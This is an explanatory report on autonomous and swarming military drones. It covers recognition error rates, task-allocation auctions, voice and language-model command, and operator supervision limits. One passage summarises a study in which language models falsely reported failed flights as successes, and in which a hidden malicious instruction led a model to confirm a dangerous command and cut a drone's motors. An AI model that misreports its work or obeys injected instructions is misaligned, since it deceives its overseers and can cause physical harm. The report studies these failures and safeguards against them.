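Detecting more of the real targets barely reduces the risk of a mistaken strike, but using the same software in an almost empty area reduces it enormously. This is also why a demonstration on a closed range can look so good. A weapon that passes such a test may be reasonably safe in an evacuated strip of front line but very dangerous on a main road 20 km behind it.

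An operator with a working link has a chance to dismiss the false alarms. A munition that attacks the first vehicle it flags, without confirmation, will hit something that is not a target about two times in three. Developers can require a higher confidence score before an attack, but the munition will then pass over more real targets.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent from one vehicle to the next. Real errors tend to cluster, because a recogniser that mistakes one common pickup for a military vehicle will probably do the same with the next one.

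### Pickups, trees and inflatable tanks

In June 2026, drones in trials for Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition to develop autonomous drone swarms, had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some of them proposed striking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area, and human commanders rejected the targets. InternetUA reports that a defence official told Bloomberg the software had probably fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

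The commanders could do that because the drones were sending targets back for confirmation over a working link. The software still proposed vehicles outside the boundary people had drawn. When a munition chooses its own targets, that boundary is one of the few human decisions left, so the weapon must not strike outside it even when the recogniser is wrong.

Some backgrounds also make targets harder to identify. Janes' *Special Report* (2026) covers a US evaluation in July of the Bumblebee V2, a drone that hunts other small drones. Its recognition software still made mistakes, and a reporter watched it lock on to a target and then lose it. An operator said the software was worse at picking out drones against trees than against the sky. Officials had seen significant improvement over nine weeks, but one of them called the technology "definitely not there yet". Because the targets were drones,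 the test does not show how well software distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones. Scaleout writes that heavy fog and snowy ground made detection harder for its models.

None of these accounts gives the two rates needed for the calculation above. Scaleout reports that its drone could locate a target to within one or two metres, but not how often it misidentified one. Janes gives no error rates, and the Pentagon official did not say how many vehicles the drones in the June trial had judged correctly. Ukraine's figure of 70% for Avengers leaves out false alarms. These rates matter most for civilians, but the public evidence on them from 2025 and 2026 is thin. Militaries may have better numbers, but outsiders cannot check them.

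Frequent retraining is the usual answer to changed surroundings. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, warns in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) that systems without updates risk losing relevance when people need them most. The company wants each battalion to train the software on data from its own drones and share the improvements with other units. According to Pixel Magazine, the promise is that a model could adapt from desert to city within a day. That would help with the Hilux problem, but a commander who trusts last month's tests may be launching software that has changed since then, and a labelling mistake in one battalion could spread to all the others.

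Enemies also change the surroundings on purpose. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery, which confuse both software and people. CSIS writes that AI can help to see through decoys and camouflage, though it cites no test that compares software with people. A thermal camera can help by showing whether a vehicle's engine has run recently. Steering software alone doesn't help, because it follows whatever the operator marked. In January 2026, Auterion (2026) announced that a single operator at a Florida range had destroyed three targets, all inflatable tanks, at once with live warheads.

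A munition that hits a decoy in an empty field is wasted. If the defenders put the decoy beside a farmhouse, the strike may also kill the family inside.

### Surrenders, and abort orders that cannot arrive

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Recognition software sorts objects by appearance, which neither condition changes much. One Ukrainian targeting kit that CSIS describes has categories that include infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. A soldier who has dropped his rifle or is lying wounded could easily get the same label as one who is about to shoot.

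A person watching the video may notice raised hands, but neither Scaleout nor Janes reports any test of whether software can recognise a surrender. Surrendering to a drone is a common enough problem on a battlefield where soldiers may meet no human enemy at all. A captured Russian quoted by CSIS saw "only drones" until he surrendered to Ukrainian soldiers. Terminal guidance poses a similar problem, because a drone locked on to a vehicle will keep going if the crew climb out with their hands up.

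An operator who still has a link can prevent this. In NORDA's test, the drone dived at a moving car while the pilot's hands were off the controls, and twice the pilot took over at the last moment and turned it away. The crew that attacked the warehouse could not have done so after losing their signal.

That period without control is growing. NORDA's early modules could lock on from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. A small drone at its top speed of about 110 km/h covers 400 metres in 13 seconds and 2,000 metres in just over a minute. The longer range lets the pilot lock on before the drone reaches the jammers. But if the link fails right after lock-on, a bus could drive up to the target during that minute, and the pilot could not call off the strike.

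Someone has to decide before the flight what the munition will do after it loses its operator. Nordic Wing, a Danish company, makes a drone that destroys itself in the air if it loses its radio link for a prolonged period or cannot find its target, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*. That is much safer than letting it hunt for something else, although the debris still falls to the ground. The length of the "prolonged" period matters a great deal, because a five-minute limit would not interrupt a one-minute dive. With a very short limit, the enemy could defeat every attack by jamming the link, which the onboard software was meant to prevent.

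A munition could also break off its attack by itself when it detects a civilian vehicle near the target, but that relies on the same kind of recognition that mistook Chevrolets for military trucks. When an abort order may not arrive, the operator must decide before locking on whether the strike would still be acceptable if nobody could change it afterwards. That may be an easy yes for a howitzer in an open field, but it may well be a no for a truck approaching a village.

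### Fewer misses, and perhaps less civilian harm

Supporters of onboard guidance have a good argument that it reduces the number of warheads that go astray. When jamming brings down an armed drone without it, the warhead lands in a place nobody chose. People interviewed by CSIS said that automatic steering raised the strike success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At 15%, nearly six drones go astray for each hit, compared with one for every three hits at 75%. Near a village, that could mean far fewer explosives landing on houses.

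Guidance also makes the result depend less on how well a tired or frightened pilot steers. The pilot can leave the steering to software and concentrate on whether the vehicle is the right target. New operators can learn the automatic functions in less than a day.

The evidence for the hit rates is reasonable but not firm. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but the rates are their estimates, and some of those companies sell the systems. Technicians quoted in *Ukranian Drones* call such weapons brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both views may be partly right. CSIS found that even highly skilled pilots usually succeed only 30–50% of the time, and that current guidance is good at reaching a tank but poor at hitting a chosen weak spot on it.

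There is much less evidence on civilian harm. The CSIS figures count successful strikes but do not record who was nearby or whether the target was what the pilot thought it was. Better steering makes the drone more likely to hit whatever the pilot marked, including an ambulance mistaken for an army truck. Cheaper and more reliable strikes may also lead commanders to order more of them. To find out how guidance affects civilian harm, researchers would have to compare civilian casualties from guided and hand-flown strikes in similar places.

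The argument is also much stronger when a pilot marks the target than when software chooses it. A pilot who marks a howitzer has already identified it, so the software only has to get the drone there. If the same steering takes its targets from the recogniser in the example, which produces 20 false alarms for every 9.5 correct detections, it will hit a wrongly flagged delivery van as reliably as a howitzer.

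## How does a swarm coordinate, and what orders can a person give it?

In a swarm, software decides which drone searches which field. The drones can go on dividing up work after the last person has lost contact with them, because a jammer that blocks a signal from an operator 20 km away may not block one from a drone 200 metres away. How the software assigns tasks affects how much a commander can know beforehand and how much an investigator can find out afterwards.

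### Planners, leaders and neighbours

The simplest arrangement is a central planner, a single computer that knows where every drone is and gives each one its task. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, point out that this concentrates communication, computing and authority in one place. That mostly helps human control, because a person can read the whole plan before the drones carry it out, and a single log records which drone had which task. However, a drone that loses its link has only its last instruction. It can finish searching its own field or fly home, but the planner can't send it to cover for a drone the enemy has shot down.

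In a leader-and-follower group, one drone receives the orders and the others keep their positions relative to it. The followers need only a short-range link to the leader, and anyone who knows the leader's route knows roughly where the rest will be. The leader's flight record also explains most of what the group did. If the leader is lost, another drone has to take over. If jamming splits the formation in two, it may end up with two leaders, each following its own version of the plan.

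In other swarms, each drone follows a few local rules rather than a plan. It might stay 50 metres from its nearest neighbour and move towards ground that no drone has covered recently. Losing a link or a drone changes little, because the others react to different neighbours. A person can predict that such a swarm will cover a valley in about 20 minutes, but not which drone will be over a particular farmhouse at a given time. Working out afterwards which drone was there requires the flight records of all the drones, and a loitering munition's records are lost on impact unless it has already transmitted them.

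### An auction with three drones

Drones can also bid for tasks. In the version that *Restricted Airspace Protection using Multi-UAV Spatio-TemporalMulti-Task Allocation* (2020) describes, each drone works out its own bids, the lowest cost wins, and the drones settle conflicts by exchanging messages. Suppose three drones have to search a wood and a quarry, and each bids the number of minutes it needs to get there:

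| Drone | Minutes to the wood | Minutes to the quarry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 12 |
| C | 11 | 9 |

Each drone can take one task and starts by bidding for the nearer one. A bids 4 for the wood, B bids 6 for the wood, and C bids 9 for the quarry. Once they have exchanged bids, B withdraws its bid for the wood because A's is better. B can't win the quarry either, because its bid of 12 would be worse than C's 9. So A searches the wood, C searches the quarry and B stays in reserve.

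This is quick, but it doesn't produce the best plan. The two drones fly for 13 minutes in total, and the second search starts after 9 minutes. If B had taken the wood and A the quarry, they would have flown for 11 minutes in total and both searches would have started within 6. A central planner comparing all six possible pairings would have found this better plan. The auction missed it because A's bid didn't reflect how easily B could have replaced it at the wood. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) notes that auctions can produce arbitrarily bad plans when drones have to visit several places in turn.

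If A's bid never reaches B, B has received no bid lower than its own 6, so both drones fly to the wood. In a search, this wastes some battery. In an attack, it could send two munitions at one truck, with the second arriving a minute later, when people may have come to help the wounded. A lost drone can also leave a place unsearched. If C wins the quarry and is then shot down, A and B still have a record of C's winning bid, so no drone searches the quarry until something clears that record.

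Lott and Honary measured how often agreement breaks down, using four simulated robots that had to share out ten targets. With perfect communication, one widely used auction method produced a complete plan that then stayed the same in 98 of 100 trials. When half the messages were lost, it produced a complete plan in only 35 trials, and the plan stayed the same in 9. Two other methods still succeeded every time. In one of them, the robots don't negotiate, because each runs the same calculation on the same data and gets the same answer. The test favored this method somewhat, since all the robots started with identical information. In simulated missions, where news of finished targets could also get lost, robots using this method made an average of 1.7 duplicate visits per mission when communication was poor.

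Planning far ahead makes auctions more fragile. When a drone loses one stop on its route to a better bid, the software also discards the later stops, because the drone's bids for them assumed it would make the earlier one. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) reports that robots using the same auction method travelled least when they planned up to twelve targets ahead if communication was perfect, but only two ahead if messages were being lost. Keeping the longer plans despite the losses increased total travel by about 14% and the longest single route by 30%. One late message can therefore rearrange many assignments, so a supervisor's screen showing where each drone will be in ten minutes may soon be wrong.

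An investigator who wants to know why B went to the wood needs the messages as B received them, because A's log would correctly show that A had won. Some methods also use chance. Lott and Honary tested one that improves its plans through random variation and selection. It found some of the shortest routes, but an investigator would also need the random numbers it used to replay its decisions.

### Swarms in name only

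Much of what people call a swarm today involves very little coordination among the drones themselves. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" describes current technology better. The drone light shows that inspire visions of Chinese swarms over Taiwan follow movements programmed entirely in advance. MIT experiments in 2006 that were called swarms took weeks to plan and relied on a ground computer. According to RUSI, Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale, and a Ukrainian specialist told the commentary's author that a true combat swarm was "the holy grail".

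RUSI still wants Britain to buy the simpler systems, because one team with a planning app can direct dozens of long-range drones. Developers at Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian units use, describe a similar division of labour, in which software helps to pick the best-placed drone and an operator confirms the target (Fink and Westlake, 2026, in *NATO Drones*). For now, this makes control easier than the word "swarm" suggests, because a person can inspect a central plan and an operator directing many drones still gives them recognisable orders.

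### From waypoints to goals

An order can spell out nearly everything or leave nearly everything to the software:

| Kind of order | Example | What the software decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Drone 2 flies to these five points | How to fly between them | Someone types a wrong coordinate |
| Preset manoeuvre | The group surrounds the quarry | Which drone goes where | The operator imagines a wide ring, but the preset one is narrow and passes over houses |
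| Goal with limits | Find rocket launchers in this area by 14:30 and stay west of the road | How to divide the area, in what order to search it, and when to look again | The commander assumes a limit but never enters it |
| Plain language | "Watch the farm and tell me if anything moves" | What the words mean, and everything above | "Anything" includes the farmer's dog |

An operator must make 30 separate entries to give six drones five waypoints each, but only one to give the swarm a goal. For this reason, armies want to command swarms by goals, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, experimented with preset swarm tactics in its OFFSET programme.

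Goals with limits resemble the orders that officers give to people, but people can also consider the reason for an order when circumstances change. If a patrol is ordered to stay west of a road because there is a village to the east, and the villagers flee west across the road, the patrol will probably see that the reason for the order now applies on its own side. Software given the same order has only the boundary to follow. It can reliably enforce limits on area and time because they depend on the drone's position and clock, but an order to avoid civilians depends on recognising them, which is much harder.

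A goal also needs a definition of success, which the commander may never see. Lott and Honary ran the same methods with two different aims, finishing as early as possible and keeping total travel low. With one method, aiming for low travel concentrated the work on far fewer robots. That might be sensible for saving batteries, but losing one busy drone would then leave much more of the search undone.

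The order is more consequential when the goal includes an attack. If a person orders a swarm to destroy any launchers in an area without further approval, the whole swarm works like Harpy.

### Orders in plain language

Suppose an officer says, "Drone two, check the wood and then hold." Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, extracts the fields a planner needs, such as the drone, the action and the place. The planner works out a route. If the text is wrong, the route may be valid but lead to the wrong place.

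Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, tested the steps before the planner with computer-generated speech in eleven accents. The system identified both the action and the drone or team correctly in 70% of trials with clean sound, and in 63% with background noise. Typical errors were "too" for "two" and "read" for "red". These scores include a step that uses context to correct such words. Without that step, they were 51% and 42%.

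The test was deliberately hard. People could barely understand some of the artificial voices, and the researchers left the drone's name out of some commands, so a trained officer with a good microphone would probably do better. But a good microphone would not stop the system from confusing "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. "Stop what you are doing" could mean either. The difference matters when a munition is over a village, because one that has only suspended its task is still overhead and armed.

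Ameri and colleagues would have the software ask for confirmation when it is unsure, and always for critical orders, including "abort". That makes sense for a survey drone that might land in a lake. But with a weapon, an operator who sees a bus approaching the target needs the abort to work at once. It would be better to require confirmation for a strike but not for calling it off.

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models do more than translate. Eleven models flew single drones through about a thousand simulated missions, choosing commands such as "take off" one at a time. With one type of autopilot, eight of the models completed at least 90% of six routine missions. Only one model still reached that level when the researchers also scored how long the drone held its position in the first mission. The models were told to hold for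 about ten seconds, but in roughly half the trials they ended the hold before eight seconds. A language model has no clock, so an order such as "wait two minutes for the civilians to leave, then continue" needs a timer in ordinary software.

The models' reports were also unreliable, listing 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. In 23 of these 62 cases, the drone's software had sent an accurate but easily misread message, most often "success" when it had accepted a movement command but the aircraft had not yet moved. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore judged every flight by its telemetry, the data sent back by the aircraft, rather than by the model's report. A supervisor who reads "sector searched, no civilians" in such a report could approve a strike based on a search that never took place.

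They also tested two safeguards. The first asked the model to confirm each dangerous command by returning a one-time code. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in a model's input, the model returned the code and cut the drone's motors in mid-air. The second, a fixed boundary outside the model's control, did much better. In 110 trials designed to take the drone out of its permitted area, the models declined 48 times, the boundary software blocked the other 62, and no drone got out. The tests used single drones, mostly in simulation, so a swarm may have problems that they did not reveal.

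*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses a comparable safeguard for swarms. A language model writes a small program for the group, and a checker rejects any action that is not on an approved list. Neither safeguard catches a permitted action in the wrong place. If the officer meant the northern farm and the model chose the southern one, both safeguards would allow the search, because searching is on the list and the southern farm is inside the boundary.

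The best protection against that mistake is to show the operator how the software interpreted the order. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* describes a system that breaks an order into preset steps and gives the operator feedback on its interpretation. If the southern farm is highlighted on the map before take-off, the officer can correct the order. The planner should then execute exactly the version on the screen, without querying the model again. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) warns that identical instructions to a language model may produce different swarm behaviour, so an order that worked in a morning rehearsal might have a different result that afternoon.

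### Fifty drones, one mistake

If 50 drones all reported that a vehicle was a missile launcher, that would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent observers. Suppose each has a 2% chance of mistaking a particular farm truck for a launcher. If their errors were independent, an average of one drone would make the mistake, and the chance of most of them making it would be practically zero, so a majority vote would protect the truck.

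Now suppose all 50 drones run the same recognition software and see the truck in the same way. The average number of mistakes is still one, but there is a 98% chance that no drone is wrong and a 2% chance that all of them are. Voting doesn't help, because the drones always give the same answer.

Real drones fall between these extremes, because they see the truck from different sides and in different light. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, written $\rho$, which is 0 when one drone's mistake tells you nothing about another's and 1 when they always make the same mistake. If every pair of drones has the same correlation, $n$ drones are worth roughly this many independent observers:

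$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between mistakes | What 50 drones are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 independent observers |
| 0.1 | about 8 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation between the drones' errors removes most of the benefit of using more drones. With a correlation of 0.5, another 50 drones would hardly change the result. A second kind of sensor, or a person who looks at the image before learning how the software classified it, could help more than dozens of extra copies of the same drone.

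Human observers aren't fully independent either. Soldiers train from the same manuals, and one who hears "launcher" over the radio is more likely to see a launcher. But a software update can give every drone in a swarm the same blind spot overnight, which doesn't happen to soldiers. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one drone can probably use it to fool the rest.

Communication can spread a mistake even among drones with different software. If one drone labels a truck a launcher and shares the label, the others may bid to attack it without checking. An operator who sees five drones converging on the truck could think that each identified it independently, when four were relying on the first drone's label.

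### Six drones on Salisbury Plain

In 2026, soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States tested drone swarms together at the British Army Warfighting Experiment. The three countries cooperate on military technology under the AUKUS security partnership. The experiment concentrated on swarming and on sharing data between the national systems. Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials* describes an earlier joint trial in 2024, in which unmanned systems from each country operated in the same airspace while a joint team retrained their AI.

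The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes soldiers commanding drones by goals, giving them an area and a type of mission. The drones flew there, divided the sector among themselves, scanned it and sent images back to the soldiers. An Australian operator called the system "pretty simple AI software". Operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. They worked in woodland and almost constant rain, which is more realistic than looking for a lone tank in a field under a clear sky.

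The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) names data sharing as the main achievement. A British swarm sent what it found to a British server, which passed it straight to the American and Australian servers. The three countries also had to agree beforehand on what a swarm was allowed to do. Agreeing on this is useful practice for a real coalition, where one ally's drone might find a target that another ally's rules forbid striking.

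The trial showed that several drones can split up a search and that three countries can exchange the results, but not that a large swarm works in combat. In the final week the three countries took turns flying their missions, and the organisers plan to add virtual drones next year to reach the numbers a real battle might involve. Neither government's account gives the share of targets the drones found or the number of false alarms. Neither describes what a swarm did after losing its link or some of its drones, which causes problems for swarms coordinated by auction or by a leader.

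The allies also pooled training images and swapped recognition models in the field. An Australian defence scientist called this "a real force multiplier", and it may well improve each country's software. But sharing also makes the three swarms more likely to make the same mistakes. If a British and an American drone both identify a launcher, a commander needs to know whether they used the same model before treating the second report as confirmation.

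### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a contest with up to $100 million in awards for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), officers should be able to state the effects they want, with constraints, timing and priorities, instead of "clicking through menus". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the sponsoring organisations, also wants a human who "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That will be hard to achieve, particularly if the drones rearrange their own tasks.

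Manson, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, reported in February that the Pentagon contest had five phases, starting with software alone. Later phases would cover sharing information about targets and, eventually, "launch to termination". Some defence officials, alarmed by the idea of putting chatbot technology into weapons, wanted to limit it to translation and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) described one bid with that limit, in which OpenAI's technology would convert voice commands into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets.

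Limiting a language model to translating orders is sensible, but the translation can still determine whether the drones attack. If a commander says "clear the road", the model has to interpret this as an order to check the road for mines, move vehicles off it, or attack whatever is on it. If it picks the last meaning, it has chosen an attack despite having no formal authority over targets. The limit works only if a person checks the translated order before the drones act on it and the planner treats "search" and "attack" as separate permissions.

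Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that by November the software had advanced enough for the Pentagon to promote it as a way for one operator to direct a mixed fleet. The announcement did not include the fleet size, how often orders were misunderstood or what happens when links fail. The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the contest ends. Manson had described it as a six-month competition, but the announcement came ten months after the launch.

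## How many drones can one person supervise?

Most armed drone operations today need more people than aircraft. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical FPV drone strike by either side in Ukraine: a pilot for each drone, an operator to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander to decide whether to attack. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical work, notes that American civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

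Armies want to reverse this ratio so that one person directs dozens of drones. Software can do much of the pilot's work, but the commander's is harder to speed up, because judging whether a vehicle is a lawful target takes about as long whether one drone found it or fifty did. One trained person can probably keep about a hundred drones flying and searching, but can likely judge targets properly for far fewer. That smaller number depends mostly on how many targets appear at once.

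### Fan-out and waiting time

The number of robots that one person can supervise effectively is their fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked it out from how long a robot can do without its operator and how much attention it then needs. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long the robot keeps working acceptably while the operator does something else. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long the operator then needs to get it back on track. While one robot works alone, the operator can help others, so:

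$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a drone can search for 300 seconds before it needs help, and each intervention takes 30 seconds, an operator who has just helped one drone can help ten more before the first needs attention again. One person can therefore supervise 11 drones. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) further developed the idea of neglect tolerance, or how well a robot works without attention, to work out how operators could use their free time to run several robots.

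The formula gives a ceiling, because it assumes that each drone asks for help exactly when the operator is free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting ($WT$):

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With 20 seconds of waiting per intervention, the operator in the example could supervise 300/50 + 1 = 7 drones instead of 11. Cummings and Mitchell also cite research in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Eleven drones would keep the operator constantly busy, and a 70% limit would reduce the number to seven even without waiting.

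Neglect time also depends on what the drone is doing and how much the operator trusts it. An operator can ignore a drone for five minutes while it searches an empty field, but not when it is about to attack. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed, and the gap grows as operators misjudge the robots more. A company that calculates crew sizes only from how well its drones fly themselves will therefore probably overstate how many drones one person can supervise.

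### When nobody notices the problem

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on 12 people, most of them military officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones already had routes and targets, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened.

Once an operator turned to a drone that needed help, fixing the problem took 82 seconds on average. Drones that had to queue waited 35 seconds, but when the operator hadn't noticed the problem, the average delay was 264 seconds. These lapses accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including all the waiting lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

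In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, but fan-out still fell by 36%. Across all versions, the average unnoticed problem lasted almost nine times as long as this veto window. This shows how much an on-the-loop arrangement relies on someone paying attention at the right moment. It doesn't mean operators would miss most vetoes, because a countdown on the screen is easier to notice than a drone in the wrong place.

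### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best-known evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that aimed at swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. In its final field exercise, in November 2021, two teams sent robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one team's system, which was built to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the other team's measurements of how the work affected the person in charge.

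Their commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. Before each shift, the team prepared a mission plan, which the commander released in stages. The commander could then add orders, such as watching a particular building. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes and returned when their batteries ran low. On the main test days the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones, but they were never all moving at once.

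A chest strap measured the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone recorded speech. Software used these data and the noise in the room to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. It classified 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3%) as overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

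The 3% figure is rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Watching is a large part of this job, and one commander attributed 35% of the workload to it. The study had only two commanders, who had both helped develop the system and used it for hours every week. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the computers, so the crew was much larger than one person.

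The longest episode of overload came while the mobile network was failing and the commander was trying to give orders to simulated vehicles. Another came while the commander was working out how many drones were still active. Both commanders found it hard to pick individual vehicles for a task when they couldn't rely on the software to do it. When position data arrived more than half a minute late, one said, "We were flying blind." An enemy with jammers would try to create these conditions constantly.

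The commanders also didn't have to recognise targets. Printed markers, like QR codes, represented fighters, civilians and bombs, and the software looked up what each marker meant. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network could carry few of them. Adams and colleagues expect that real target recognition, with its errors, could increase the workload. In The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams describes the work as a first step towards the data needed for large delivery fleets.

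OFFSET is good evidence that one expert can keep a large group of robots busy, but almost none about how many real targets that person could check. Its result is consistent with the much lower numbers from fan-out formulas because one order at Fort Campbell could move dozens of vehicles. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, criticises older fan-out models for covering only one-to-one interaction, where the operator deals with each robot separately.

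### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that people still lose track of individual drones at fairly small numbers. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, gave six professional pilots a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of a city, where up to 15 simulated drones were inspecting buildings. The pilots could supervise five to ten drones and stay aware of what was happening. With more, they mostly waited for something to go wrong and then reacted. That may be fine for building inspection, where a drone in trouble can hover, but an operator has little time to react once a munition is in its final dive.

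Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it compared with keeping the number the same. After a small reduction, several people described relief, but they tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the number had not changed. A real system could flag a missing drone automatically, so the test measures how well people keep track of a group more than how well they would run a mission.

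According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, people tend to see more than three or four objects as a group, and can quickly judge the group's average direction or size. A supervisor may quickly notice that a swarm is drifting east but miss one drone that has turned towards a village.

### Seconds per target

Once a swarm starts to propose targets, the number of drones matters less than the number of proposals. If $m$ people share $n$ proposals equally and have to finish within time $T$, each proposal gets:

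$$t = \frac{mT}{n}$$

The recogniser in the earlier example produced about 30 alarms in an area with 1,010 vehicles, and 20 of the alarms were false. If one person has to review them all within five minutes, before the vehicles move on, that person has about 10 seconds per alarm, including the time needed to find the right image and work out where it is on the map.

| Time per alarm | Who could review 30 alarms at this pace | What they could check |
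|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | One person in 5 minutes | Whether one clear image shows a few expected features |
| 20 seconds | One person in 10 minutes | The image and a few seconds of video |
| 90 seconds | Three people in 15 minutes | The surroundings, an older image and the positions of friendly units |
| 5 minutes | Ten people in 15 minutes | Whether civilians come and go, or what another unit knows about the place |

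The first two rows resemble tasks that researchers have used to study people under time pressure. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone saw 10 seconds of video after an alert and then had up to 7 seconds to choose an action. These limits don't show that the same amount of time is enough to decide on a strike. The last two rows are estimates, and a slow radio link could make those checks take much longer.

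Ten seconds may be enough to confirm that an object is a howitzer if someone has already established that the area is empty of civilians, but it isn't enough to judge from scratch whether a strike beside a row of houses would be proportionate. Reviewers who are short of time may also accept the software's label without checking it.

A reviewer's average workload can hide short periods of overload. If a swarm proposes 30 targets in an hour and each review takes 30 seconds, the reviewer is busy for only a quarter of the hour. But if ten of those proposals arrive together because the swarm has found a convoy, the reviewer won't start on the last one for four and a half minutes. By then the convoy may be three kilometres further on.

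If ten drones propose targets at once and a person must approve each strike, nine drones wait while the reviewer checks the first target. If strikes go ahead unless the reviewer vetoes them within 30 seconds, the reviewer has time to check one target properly, and the software attacks the other nine.

### Displays, alerts and referrals

A better display can help, but adding more advice doesn't always improve it. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's display highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested how to reschedule attacks. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the result is tentative.

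Alerts save operators from watching everything, but they only help with problems that software can detect, such as a low battery. If the recognition software misclassifies a delivery van as an army truck, the operator sees another high-confidence target proposal and gets no alert.

Another approach is to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) had people sort objects on a simulated radar screen into hostile and non-hostile under time pressure. Their software accounted for people making more mistakes as they got more cases, and referred the cases where human review would most reduce the expected penalty for errors. This worked better than choosing how many cases to refer without examining each one.

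The costs entered in such a system determine what people see. In one illustration, Kaza and colleagues set the cost of wrongly calling something hostile at 8, of missing a hostile object at 12, and of each referral at 0.5. Suppose the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time:

| Software's estimate that the object is hostile | Expected cost if software decides | Expected cost if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
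| 50% | 4.0 | **1.5** |
| 90% | **0.8** | 1.66 |

The software refers a target with a 50% chance of being hostile to a person, but classifies one with a 90% chance itself. If a "hostile" label triggered an immediate attack, one in ten attacks at that 90% level would hit something that wasn't hostile, and no person would have checked the target. The software would refer the 90% case only if the penalty assigned to a wrongful attack were above about 17.6. For strikes, it would be safer to let software discard unlikely targets but still send every proposed attack to a person.

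### Taking over from the software

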